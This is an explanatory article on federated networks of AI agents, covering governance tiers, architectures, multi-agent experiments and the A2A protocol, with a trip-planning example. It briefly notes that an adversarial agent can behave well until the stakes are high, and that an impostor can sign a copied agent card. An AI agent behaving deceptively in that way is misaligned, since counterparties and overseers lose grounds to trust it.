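# Federated networks of AI agents and people: how they are built and how far they can be trusted

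## What is a federated network of agents and people?

In a federated network of AI agents and people, software agents that belong to different people and organisations work with one another, and with people, under rules that all the members have accepted. Each member runs its own agents, and no member runs the whole network. Independent bodies in aviation and international payments have cooperated under common rules in a similar way for decades. Federation has become a practical question for AI because companies now sell agents that shop, book, negotiate and send email for customers, and some of those agents will have to deal with other agents.

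### Agents, principals and delegation

An agent is an AI system that works in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or an email account, observes the result and repeats. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The agents relevant to federated networks run on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Software called a harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. Developers can also put approval checkpoints in the harness, so the same model may run almost unattended in one product and stop before every payment in another. In this literature, words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe output that would count as planning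 or negotiating if a person had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A counterparty is an agent or person on the other side of an interaction who answers to a different principal. Delegation means giving another agent or person a task and the authority needed to do it. For example, a person delegates when they connect a card with a €300 limit and tell an agent to buy a train ticket, but not when they only ask it which trains run on Friday.

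Software can also delegate to people. *The keys to your accounts*, a September 2026 explainer in the Hindustan Times, relays a Reuters report about Muse, a personal agent that Meta sells. Businesses kept hanging up on Muse's AI voice, so Meta tested a "human concierge" feature on half its employees, with contractors quietly placing some of the calls. Meta withdrew the feature after staff objected.

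### Who directs the work, and who governs the agents

The word "federated" conflates these two questions. Directing the work means splitting a task, assigning the parts and combining the results. An agent that does this is an orchestrator. Governing an agent means setting its objectives and permissions, inspecting what it has done, and correcting or stopping it.

The answers vary independently. A commercial coding agent that starts several worker agents on parts of a programming job has one director and one governor. Two employees' assistants may interact through a shared company calendar with nobody directing either of them, although the company governs both. Contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, send their own coding agents to work in parallel on the project's code, under a common licence and the maintainers' review, but no one directs or governs all those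 agents. A travel broker's agent might split a holiday into flights, rooms and transfers and hand each part to a supplier's agent. It would direct the whole job, but the broker could not change any settings in the suppliers' systems.

Federation describes how a network is governed, so a federated network may or may not have an orchestrator. The boundaries between its members can also fall within a single company. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority, down to a single team, so a large firm whose divisions each control their own agents can be federated internally.

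"Federated" has a different meaning in two older terms. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices or servers. Federated login lets an account at one organisation open services at another, as when a university password opens a journal's website.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by asking how much common governance binds any two agents that interact, at a minimum.

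Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Trust is based on provenance. The organisation knows each agent directly because it built or procured the agent and chose its permissions. An agent bought from a vendor still belongs to this tier, since the organisation and the vendor are jointly deploying a single agent. When something fails, the organisation can change any part of the system on its own authority.

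Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment under a shared framework, which consists of a binding agreement between the members and the technical infrastructure their agents use. The framework mediates trust between members. A member cannot inspect a counterparty's agent, but it can rely on the framework to establish what the counterparty has promised and what happens if it breaks that promise. The report's analogy is a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because the International Civil Aviation Organization supplies common rules. Members may write such rules together, or a single mediator may set them, as Amazon does for the retailers whose pricing software competes on its marketplace. Such a mediator has considerable power over the terms of entry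 but does not govern the members' agents.

An open environment is one where agents meet with no common governing authority. An agent's operator cannot assume that a counterparty's incentives are compatible with its own, or even know whether the counterparty is a machine. The sensible default is to distrust counterparties and to contain and check every interaction. The report describes trust in this tier as "verified or absent". At present it is mostly absent, because cryptographic standards for proving identity exist but no widely trusted body issues such proofs to agents. A record of good behaviour is only limited evidence that an agent can be trusted, because an adversary can make it behave well until the stakes are high enough.

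The risks accumulate from one tier to the next. An error that can spread among one company's agents can also spread among agents from ten companies, where no company can trace or stop it alone.

A company can also misjudge which tier it is in, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen with systems built for human customers. A company that puts a customer-service agent on its website seems to be under singular governance, since it governs the only agent involved. Once a customer sends her own agent, the company's agent is dealing with one that the company doesn't control and hasn't tested against. If the customer has agreed to the company's terms and the company can rely on her to keep them, the two agents operate under federated governance. If she is anonymous or the company can't rely on her, they are in an open environment. Telling these cases apart therefore requires judging whether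 the customer will comply, and a ticked box under the terms of use is weak evidence that she will.

The company may not notice the change. It can build a separate interface for agents, but it cannot make anyone use it, and capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. Telephones offer little protection, because Muse can call US businesses and talk to whoever answers. Some companies have responded by blocking agents or their users. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its site on 20 September 2026, citing its terms of service, and that Resy, an American restaurant-booking platform, locked out users whose agents kept checking it for tables. One of them was a venture capitalist whose agent, Instinct, had contacted Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to CNN.

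This warning is slightly at odds with the same report's statement that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. The two are compatible only if opening a public channel itself counts as such a decision. On that reading, any business with an AI agent answering enquiries on its website or by phone has made the decision, whether or not it meant to.

### An example: three friends plan a trip

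Suppose Hannah, Joe and Wen want to spend four days together in Trieste. Each has a personal agent from a different company. The agents have to agree on dates and a price range, then contact a travel broker, whose agent compares offers and passes the request to a hotel's agent. Rival products of this kind already exist. NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026) lists Instinct, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as competitors.

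| Principal | Knows, and has not told the others | Wants | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | She can spend €500 at most | A cheap trip, without explaining why | Her card limit; approval of every payment |
| Joe | Hospital appointments rule out two weekends | Dates that work, with the reason kept private | Access to his calendar and email |
| Wen | He would pay more for a quiet room | Comfort and a quick decision | A budget that his agent may spend without asking |
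| The broker | The commission each hotel pays | A completed booking, preferably a lucrative one | Its terms of use; which offers it shows, and in what order |
| The hotel | How many rooms are empty; its lowest acceptable price | Full rooms at a good price | Its prices, rooms and cancellation rules |

All five want a booking, but they differ over who gains from it. Joe's agent needs to read his calendar to do its job, but Joe needs it to keep most of the contents private. If the hotel's agent confirms the wrong weekend, Hannah cannot undo the booking herself. She has to use the hotel's cancellation rules or any dispute process the broker provides. The three friends can also message each other or phone the hotel's night manager, and something said in those conversations may cause the agents' plan to fail.

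The friends don't fully control their own agents either. A Muse user decides which accounts the agent may reach and whether it may send email or only read it, but Meta supplies the model and the machine. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on a dedicated cloud computer that no other user's agent can reach, and a second agent, the Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. This is Meta's description of its own product, and an outside researcher has already reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's machine. The makers also have commercial interests. Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. If the hotel in Trieste paid such a fee, the company behind Hannah's agent would earn money from the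 seller she was bargaining with.

The trip also includes examples of every tier. If the broker runs several agents internally, they are under singular governance. Dealings through the broker are federated once the friends and the hotel have all accepted its terms. If Joe's agent skips the broker and tries the hotel's public website, it is in an open environment. The three personal agents are also in an open environment when they discuss dates among themselves, unless their makers have agreed on common rules. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one agent in any interaction, and they leave dealings between personal agents to future work.

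### How far such networks exist today

The personal agent Lindy appeared in early 2024, and Manus followed in early 2025. Personal agents reached a wide audience in the second half of 2026. Instinct, an invitation-only service that people text or call, began to open to more users in August, and Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September.

Muse has the larger user numbers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on an earnings call on 21 October that more than 10 million people had started using it, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that he also said about a quarter of users engaged with it daily. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites estimates from Sensor Tower, a market-data firm, of 10.2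 million American downloads in the first 40 days and a seven-day retention rate of 30%. By late November, when Muse reached the United Kingdom, The Week's *Muse* put American and Canadian downloads at 11 million. If the two download counts are comparable, growth slowed sharply after the first six weeks. Heavy promotion may explain part of the early surge, since Sensor Tower also estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October.

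Instinct's size is harder to establish. It passed 100,000 users within weeks of its summer release, according to data from the research firm Dealroom in Lebanon24's *من شركة ناشئة إلى تقييم 10 مليارات دولار.. ما قصة إنستنت؟*, and had published no newer total by 22 November. An October article in Hindustan Times reported growth of about 10% a day. If that rate held, the user base would grow 17-fold in a month, so the summer count is a poor guide to the current one. The company also says that around half of those who sign up still use the service weekly after the first month, and that about 40% connect a credit card within three weeks. The card figure is the better measure of delegation because it counts people who gave the agent the means to spend. Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק* reported that Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, puts transactions through the service at a yearly rate of close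 to $1 billion, about half of it from travel.

These figures cover agents dealing with websites, call centres and people, and do not measure how often agents deal with one another. The best evidence on that is older and narrower. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Organisations had many agents but were not connecting them across business functions. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents. In customer-facing systems, one agent might route a query to a specialist, but often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the whole original request, which left little room for misunderstanding. The finding comes from consultations with a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups (the report thanks ten people for them), and it concerns organisations' own agents. It also predates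 Muse, so it cannot show whether personal agents have since begun to deal with one another.

Where agents do work across company lines, the other side is usually still human. Pactum's agents negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates for operators such as DHL, mostly with human carriers.

Companies are making agreements about agents one at a time. Hindustan Times reports that Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, is making it easier for Muse and Instinct to buy from its vendors, and that Meta is working with Walmart and Expedia. Instinct won over some restaurant-booking companies by promising to stop its agents from reserving large numbers of tables and cancelling all but one. That promise resembles a shared framework with a single rule, but it binds only Instinct. Other companies can send agents to the same booking sites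 without making any such promise.

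## How does it differ from a hierarchy, and which works better?

In a hierarchy, one agent or company can see, assign and stop the work of all the others. A federated network has no one with that authority over the whole, though it may have many with authority over smaller parts. How much this difference matters depends on how the agents connect and who owns them. For the trip to Trieste, the agents could be arranged in at least four ways.

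### Four ways to plan the trip

Suppose the friends drop their personal agents and hand the trip to one company. Its orchestrator collects Hannah's €500 limit, Joe's appointments and Wen's wish for a quiet room. It then gives one worker agent the dates, another the flights and another the hotel, and the workers report only to the orchestrator. This system is easy to redirect. If the flight worker finds nothing on Friday, the orchestrator can move the whole search to Saturday. But all three friends have to tell the company things they have not told each other.

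A coordinator can combine the friends' wishes without holding their raw data. Each friend's data stays in a closed silo, and an agent inside the silo sends out only what the job needs, so Joe's agent lists his free weekends without mentioning the hospital. The silos never contact each other. The hard part is deciding how much detail to remove. If Hannah's agent reports her limit as "€400 to €600", the coordinator may settle on a €550 trip that she can't afford. Reporting exactly €500 would avoid that mistake but reveal her limit to the coordinator.

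Intermediaries could instead connect two groups of agents. The friends' agents would join a service that all three friends trust, and the hotels' agents would join the broker. The friends' service would work out the dates and send the broker a request for three people, with two possible weekends and a price range. The broker would not learn which friend is short of money, and the hotels would learn only what the broker passes on.

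The friends' agents can also work without an intermediary. In a peer-to-peer network, Joe's agent proposes dates directly to Hannah's and Wen's, and any of the three may contact a hotel. No outside company sees the whole exchange, but nobody keeps track of it, so the friends end up with two hotel bookings if Hannah's and Wen's agents both take on the job.

| Design | Who sees the data | Who can stop the work | What one failure does |
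|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator with workers | The orchestrator's operator sees everything | The operator can stop all of it | The orchestrator can replace a lost worker; losing the orchestrator stops everything |
| Closed silos and a coordinator | Each silo holds its own data; the coordinator sees summaries | The coordinator's operator; each owner can also withdraw a silo | Losing a silo removes one person's constraints; losing the coordinator stops everything |
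| Groups joined through intermediaries | Each intermediary sees what passes through it | Nobody can stop everything; each intermediary can halt its own traffic | Losing an intermediary cuts off its group, and the other groups carry on |
| Peer-to-peer network | Each agent sees what the others send it | Nobody; owners can stop only their own agents | Losing an agent removes that agent, though others may wait for its reply |

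In the table, only the orchestrator and its workers are assumed to share an owner. If one company owned every agent in a peer-to-peer network, it could stop them all.

The designs also need very different numbers of connections. If one of 100 agents serves as a hub for the rest, 99 connections are enough. If every agent connects to every other, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. If the agents form ten groups of ten with one hub each, the groups contain 90 connections and linking the hubs to each other adds 45, for a total of 135. The grouped design needs only 36 more connections than the single hub, and losing a hub isolates nine agents instead of 99. But a message between ordinary members of different groups passes through two hubs, and either could read or alter it unless the agents encrypt and sign their messages. A connection between agents with different owners may also require a contract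 or an identity check, so 4,950 of them would be a burden even if sending messages were free.

### Facilitators, KQML and FIPA

Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel of Stanford described the design with intermediaries in "Software Agents", a 1994 article in Communications of the ACM. They wanted programs by different authors to exchange services without knowing how the others worked. Such programs could coordinate directly, by inviting bids for a task or by telling each other in advance what they could do, but Genesereth and Ketchpel expected this to use too many resources on a network of millions of programs. They proposed instead that each agent communicate only with a local program called a facilitator, and that the facilitators communicate with one another. An agent told its facilitator what it offered and what it needed, and the facilitator found a match and translated messages where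 necessary.

They called this a federation because the agents gave up some of their autonomy to the facilitators. Reid and colleagues stress nearly the opposite, calling a network federated because its members keep control of their own agents.

The agents also needed a common language. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of research that the American defence agency DARPA sponsored in the early 1990s. It labelled each message with its purpose. A "tell" message passed on a fact, "ask-if" requested one, and "advertise" announced a service. The content could use any language that both sides understood. The early definitions of these labels were informal, so two teams could implement KQML and still disagree about what a message committed its sender to.

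In 1996 companies and researchers set up the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) to turn such work into industrial standards. FIPA specified directories, message formats and patterns of conversation, and formally defined messages by what the sender believes and intends. For example, an agent that sent an "inform" message was supposed to believe the statement and intend the receiver to believe it too. Researchers used the standards widely, often through JADE, a free toolkit from Telecom Italia. FIPA never won the commercial support its founders had hoped for, and in 2005 it became a standards committee of the IEEE, the engineering association.

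Several explanations are plausible, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. A company could not inspect the beliefs of a competitor's program, so it could not check whether the program complied with the standard. The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised this problem in 1998 and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Two firms using FIPA's message format also still had to agree on a detailed vocabulary for, say, hotel rooms, and once they had done that, ordinary web services could carry the messages more simply. Finally, few firms had agents to connect, so a standard for dealing with other people's agents was worth little to them.

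Language models ease the vocabulary problem, since a model can usually interpret a room description that nobody coded in advance. They don't help with the problem Singh identified, because a hotel can't read the beliefs of Hannah's agent, just as it couldn't read a program's beliefs in 1998.

### Current designs

Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, develop the silo design in more detail, giving each subject, rather than each person, its own silo. When a user asks about treatment for high blood pressure, the coordinator sends the question to a medical agent, which can read clinical records but not debts or legal disputes. If the user also wants the treatment to be affordable, the coordinator consults a financial agent separately. Each agent replaces exact values with ranges or broader categories before sending anything. Pesare and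 colleagues argue that filtering only the final answer would be too late, because an exact figure that has crossed into another domain may already have shaped intermediate steps that no filter can identify.

They call this pattern "federated", but all its silos serve one user inside one system. In Reid and colleagues' terms, it would normally fall under singular governance. Extending it to three friends would require deciding who runs the coordinator, which isn't necessary for a single user.

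Pesare and colleagues also describe a peer-to-peer pattern for questions on which reasonable people disagree. Each agent represents a different position and communicates directly with every other agent. The system measures their consensus and nudges them towards compromise when the discussion stalls or polarises. If they still disagree, the human user sees the remaining positions and decides. This removes the orchestrator, but whoever designs the consensus measure and the nudges has a good deal of influence. The trip has three human users, and the pattern does not specify whose decision would be final. Both patterns come from a self-described vision paper, which supports them with worked scenarios.

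In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) extend the peer-to-peer idea to open networks of strangers. They point out that a file-sharing network only has to find who holds a known file. An agent network may have to find someone who can "analyze a dataset, write a report, and generate figures", so potential partners must understand the request before they can answer it.

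Each node in their design has three layers. A personal agent at the top plans for its user, a "protocol adaptation layer" in the middle turns the user's goal into network operations, and peer-to-peer software at the bottom carries messages. A task runs in two stages. First, the agent broadcasts a short digest of the task, and other agents use language models to judge whether it suits them and, if so, ask to connect. Then the connected agents check each other's identity and record, negotiate who does what and who gains what, and carry out the work.

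For the trip, hotels could find the three friends without a broker, but the digest would also reveal to many strangers that three people plan to be in Trieste on certain dates. Zhang and colleagues say they have not built a complete network. They simulated discovery and reputation and measured the overhead of a prototype identity check. The mechanism for writing new cooperation rules for each task exists only as a design and an evaluation plan.

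Mycelium is a prototype inspired by the federated social web, where people on separately run servers can follow and message one another. Luis Quintanilla presented it in April 2026 at FediForum, an event about open social technologies. It uses components in the style of AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. An agent's identity can move between hosts, much as a domain name can, and its work is logged in signed records. Someone posts a task, agents claim it, and one of them is assigned the work and reports when it is done. If the work passes a check, that agent earns a "reputation stamp" linked to the evidence.

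The session notes, FediForum's *Mycelium* (2026), show how much of this still depends on one component. The "Mayor" keeps the registry, splits tasks, matches them to agents, coordinates the work, verifies the results and vouches for them. It has the role of a 1994 facilitator with added powers, and it judges work that it assigned. Quintanilla wants these roles to become separate, replaceable and open to community control. lqdev's *Mycelium at FediForum* (2026), which he posted under his online name, lists what the prototype does not solve: privacy boundaries, governance, gaming of reputation, resistance to abuse, and federation across real infrastructure. That list covers most of what Mycelium needs to become a working federated network. The draft specification, *Federated Agent Orchestration on Open Social Protocols*, proposes encrypted rooms for private coordination, but it carries a notice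 that AI generated its contents under human direction.

A project's name is a poor guide to whether its design is federated. *Federation of Agents*, by Giusti, Werner and colleagues, describes a "distributed orchestration framework", which still has an orchestrator. UNaIVERSE makes people and agents equal nodes, though its name doesn't mention federation.

### What the experiments have measured

The usual argument for decentralising is that a network without a central controller can grow more easily, adapt locally and survive the loss of a part. Zhu (2026), in *The Internet of Agentic AI*, weighs these benefits against communication overhead, coordination failures, the need to manage trust, and unwanted behaviour that emerges from many local interactions. Experiments have begun to measure some of these drawbacks, but in most of them all the agents work for the same principal. They therefore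 measure the drawbacks of decentralising the work but provide little evidence about the value of letting people keep their own agents.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The designs were a single agent and four kinds of team. Centralised teams had an orchestrator. In decentralised teams, every agent debated with every other. In independent teams, the workers never communicated, and a final step joined their answers without checking them. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between workers. All the designs had the same prompts and tools, and matched computing budgets.

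| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Finding information on websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

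The type of task made far more difference than the shape of the team. In these five sets, the two kinds of team were never more than about five percentage points apart, and each beat the other at least twice. A team nearly doubled the single agent's success in financial analysis and cut it by 40% or more in Minecraft. In the sixth set, command-line work in Terminal-Bench, a hierarchy led by an orchestrator reduced success from 34.4% to 27.8%, while independent workers did about as well as one agent.

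Judging from records of the runs, the difference seems to depend on whether the work can be divided. A company analysis splits into regulatory news, financial filings and operations, which three agents can research at once. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the item. An orchestrated team put one agent in charge of the recipe and another in charge of the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting had immediate access to both. Planning the trip involves both kinds of work. Agents can search for flights and rooms in parallel, but they have to settle the dates before booking either.

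The teams used much more computation than a single agent, which took 7.2 turns per task on average. A decentralised team took 26.1, a centralised one 27.7 and a hybrid 44.3. Most of the increase came from using a team at all. Working without an orchestrator took no more turns than working with one, at least in teams of this size.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule for when a team will do better than a single agent. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero at P = 0.17, or about 45% of tasks solved, so extra agents should help below that level and hurt above it. The researchers call this their most robust finding, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The result that survives their strictest corrections is that teams do better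 on tasks where a single agent also does well. The term that produces the threshold is no longer statistically significant once they account for having only six sets of tasks. The rule did correctly predict whether a team would help in 15 of 16 pairings of model and task set, though each pairing used only 20 tasks.

The researchers report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. When the researchers compared failed tasks, a team's failure rate was roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

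The breakdown by type of error is more useful for the trip. Agents left out something already established at a rate of between 15.8% and 25.2% at baseline, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Joe's two blocked weekends are least likely to be left out of the plan if one orchestrator keeps the whole record, but that arrangement also requires him to share the most.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also suggests that keeping information together helps. With equal budgets of "thinking" tokens (the units of text a model generates while it reasons), one agent matched or beat five team designs on questions that require combining several facts, except when the single agent could no longer make good use of the information it had. A federated network has a related handicap, because its members deliberately withhold information from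 one another. That might make a team the better choice, but the experiment did not test this, because it impaired an agent's use of information it already had and no agent withheld information from another.

Three other papers from 2026 study larger groups. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* the largest teams had nine agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* reports that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents in web-development tasks. Total use kept rising as the team grew, so eight is not necessarily the cheapest size. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* describes a system that scaled to 128 agents by having them publish to a shared store, cite one another's messages and take up whatever looked useful. No agent assigned work or waited for a particular agent to finish. When the researchers added a broken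 agent to seven healthy ones, the group still scored 19.4%, the same as the seven alone. However, the broken agent published nothing, which is easier for a group to handle than convincing falsehoods. The design also makes every agent depend on the store.

A network without an appointed leader can still form a hub. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained groups of agents on collective rewards, private messages settled into a hub-and-spoke pattern while the agents paid close attention to a public channel. As the groups grew, their total code output rose more slowly than group size, while their public communication rose faster. If a federated network formed a hub in the same way, the hub's owner would gain power that the shared framework had not granted. However, these agents shared their rewards, so they had less reason to resist a hub than agents with competing principals would have.

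The test closest to the trip is Yang and Shi's *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which checked the 45% rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a team in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database and a third advised on policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In their main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. The rule predicted that a team would help in two combinations, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower in those. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, after using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

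However, the team was handicapped by an orchestrator that planned without seeing the technical descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The outcome also depended on how the customer was simulated, since a different simulator turned the one tie into a 10-point win for the team. The study is better evidence against this team than against teams in general.

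It does at least include someone outside the team. The customer has information that the agents need, and in the telecoms tasks also operates a device that the agents cannot control. But a language model played the customer, who had no personal agent to bargain with the company's. For Hannah, the result favours one capable personal agent over a team of specialists. It gives her no reason to merge that agent with Joe's and Wen's. A single merged agent might well plan the trip faster, but it would have to read Joe's calendar and know what both Hannah and Wen can spend, and the experiments do not count that loss of privacy.

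## How do agents find each other and hand over work?

Suppose the three friends have settled on 13 to 16 May and a limit of €90 a night each. Hannah's agent has to find another agent that can book the rooms, decide whether to use it, hand over the request, track the work and collect the result. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol, or set of rules for exchanging messages, that covers most of these steps. Google published it in April 2025, and the first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026.

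### One request, step by step

Hannah's agent starts with the web address of a travel broker. An agent that uses the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol publishes an agent card, a file called agent-card.json. The file sits in the same place on every site, so Hannah's agent can find it from the address. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to give the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it accepts requests, the formats it handles and its skills. A skill is an entry such as "book hotel rooms", with a description and, optionally, example requests. The card can also name the company that provides the agent and the kind of login the agent requires.

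A2A leaves the choice of partner to the agents. Hannah's agent compares the skills listed on the card with what the friends need, but the broker wrote that list itself. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) likens the card's example requests to product copy.

If the card looks suitable, Hannah's agent sends a message asking for three single rooms. A message has one or more parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. The broker's agent can answer a simple question, such as whether the broker covers Trieste, with a single message. For a booking, it opens a task with an identifier and reports the task's state as the work proceeds.

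| State | What it could mean for the booking |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The broker's agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | It is comparing hotels |
| Input required | It needs an answer, such as whether a shared bathroom is acceptable |
| Authorisation required | It needs access or permission, such as approval to charge a card |
| Completed | It has finished, and the result is ready |
| Failed | It has stopped because of an error |
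| Cancelled | The task ended early, usually at the client's request |
| Rejected | It has declined the job |

A ninth state, "unspecified", covers tasks whose condition is unknown. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an agent-infrastructure project that Cisco started, points out that when a task pauses for permission, A2A does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

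Hannah's agent can follow the task by asking for its state at intervals, keeping a connection open for live updates, or giving the broker an address for notifications. By default, the agent's request stays open until the task finishes or pauses, which Ghumare considers sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute job. The A2A specification contradicts itself on this default, since another passage requires the same operation to return immediately.

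The result arrives as an artifact, in this case a confirmation with the dates, price and booking reference. The agents use messages to converse during the task, but under the specification, clients should not rely on them for critical information. The broker's agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some. If the broker's agent mentions only in a progress message that the rate is non-refundable, Hannah's agent may never receive that warning, so the condition belongs in the artifact.

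Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected tasks are permanently closed. A request to cancel a completed task returns an error, so the friends cannot undo a booking by cancelling the task that produced it. Hannah's agent would have to open a new task and ask to cancel the booking under the hotel's rules.

A lost connection can also cause a double booking. If the connection drops just after Hannah's agent sends its request, her agent can't tell whether the request arrived. Each message has an identifier that the broker's agent may use to recognise a repeat, but A2A does not require this. A careful agent would check before trying again, which version 1.0 makes easier by letting a client list its tasks.

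Throughout this, Hannah's agent sees only the card, the messages, the task's state and the result. It has no access to the broker's agent's model, tools, memory or plan. It may not learn that the broker's agent has passed the job to a hotel's agent, because that handover is a separate task in which the broker's agent is the client. If the hotel stops answering, Hannah's agent may still see the state of its own task as "working".

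### Tools and other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. The hotel's agent might use MCP to read the hotel's room database and A2A to deal with the broker's agent. A tool performs a defined operation, such as returning the free rooms for a given date, while an agent that receives a task can ask questions, decline, take a day to do it or pass the work on.

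The choice of protocol affects who does the planning. If the hotel offered its booking system to Hannah's agent as an MCP tool, Hannah's agent would decide every step and the hotel's software would carry out the calls. Under A2A, Hannah's agent hands over a goal and the hotel's agent works out how to meet it, which also gives the hotel more influence over the outcome. The distinction depends partly on how a company presents its software, since it can put an agent behind something that looks like a tool.

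### From Google to the Agentic AI Foundation

On 23 June 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it had taken over A2A from Google. By then, more than 100 companies supported the protocol. The founding organisations included Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, several of which compete with Google. IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August.

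A2A moved again on 17 August 2026, to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, so A2A remains under its umbrella. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes A2A as moving from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio to a body that deals only with agents.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and lists uses in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. Huawei has adopted A2A for exchanges between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside apps. Tencent is using A2A to connect WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can start messages or calls through them. These are agents from different companies handing over work, which Reid and colleagues' consultations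 in mid-2026 suggested was rare. However, the announcement gives no traffic figures, and a company can support a standard without using it much.

### What a signed card proves

Version 1.0 also lets a publisher sign its agent card with a cryptographic key. A valid signature proves that the card has not changed since someone signed it and that the signer held a particular key. The signature only partly verifies identity, although the foundation presents it as a way to verify identity.

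An impostor could register a web address that resembles the broker's, copy the broker's card and sign it with his own key. The signature would be mathematically valid, so Hannah's agent could detect the fraud only if it knew which key belongs to the real broker, or trusted somebody who vouches for keys. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the client's operator has to decide which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a signer withdraws one. Signing is also optional, so a missing signature does not by itself indicate fraud.

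The real broker's signature doesn't make the card accurate either. The broker could sign a card that claims contracts with fifty hotels in Trieste when it has five. A card also describes an agent in general, so Hannah's agent would need a separate credential to show that it may spend her money on this trip.

### Ways of finding an agent

So far Hannah's agent has had the broker's address from the start. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, also covers agents that look for a partner partway through a task, when they find they need one. An agent can do this in several ways.

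| Method | What Hannah's agent needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known address | The broker's web address, or a stored copy of its card | It cannot turn up a broker that nobody has mentioned |
| Curated directory | A directory that it trusts | The operator decides who appears, and in what order |
| Distributed index | An agent's identifier | It is better at locating a named agent than at suggesting one |
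| Search by meaning | A description of the job | A well-written profile can outrank a better agent |

A known address is enough inside a company, where a developer can list the partners in a settings file. This becomes awkward when partners change often. A curated directory, or registry, solves that problem by collecting cards in one place, which may be a company's internal catalogue or a public marketplace. But the A2A Project's official guidance, *Agent Discovery*, included no standard way to query a directory in mid-2025, and a version online in March 2026, *Agent Discovery in A2A*, still lacked one. An agent written for one directory may therefore need new code to use another. The directory's operator also gains some of a broker's power, because it could list hotels that pay it ahead of hotels that suit the friends.

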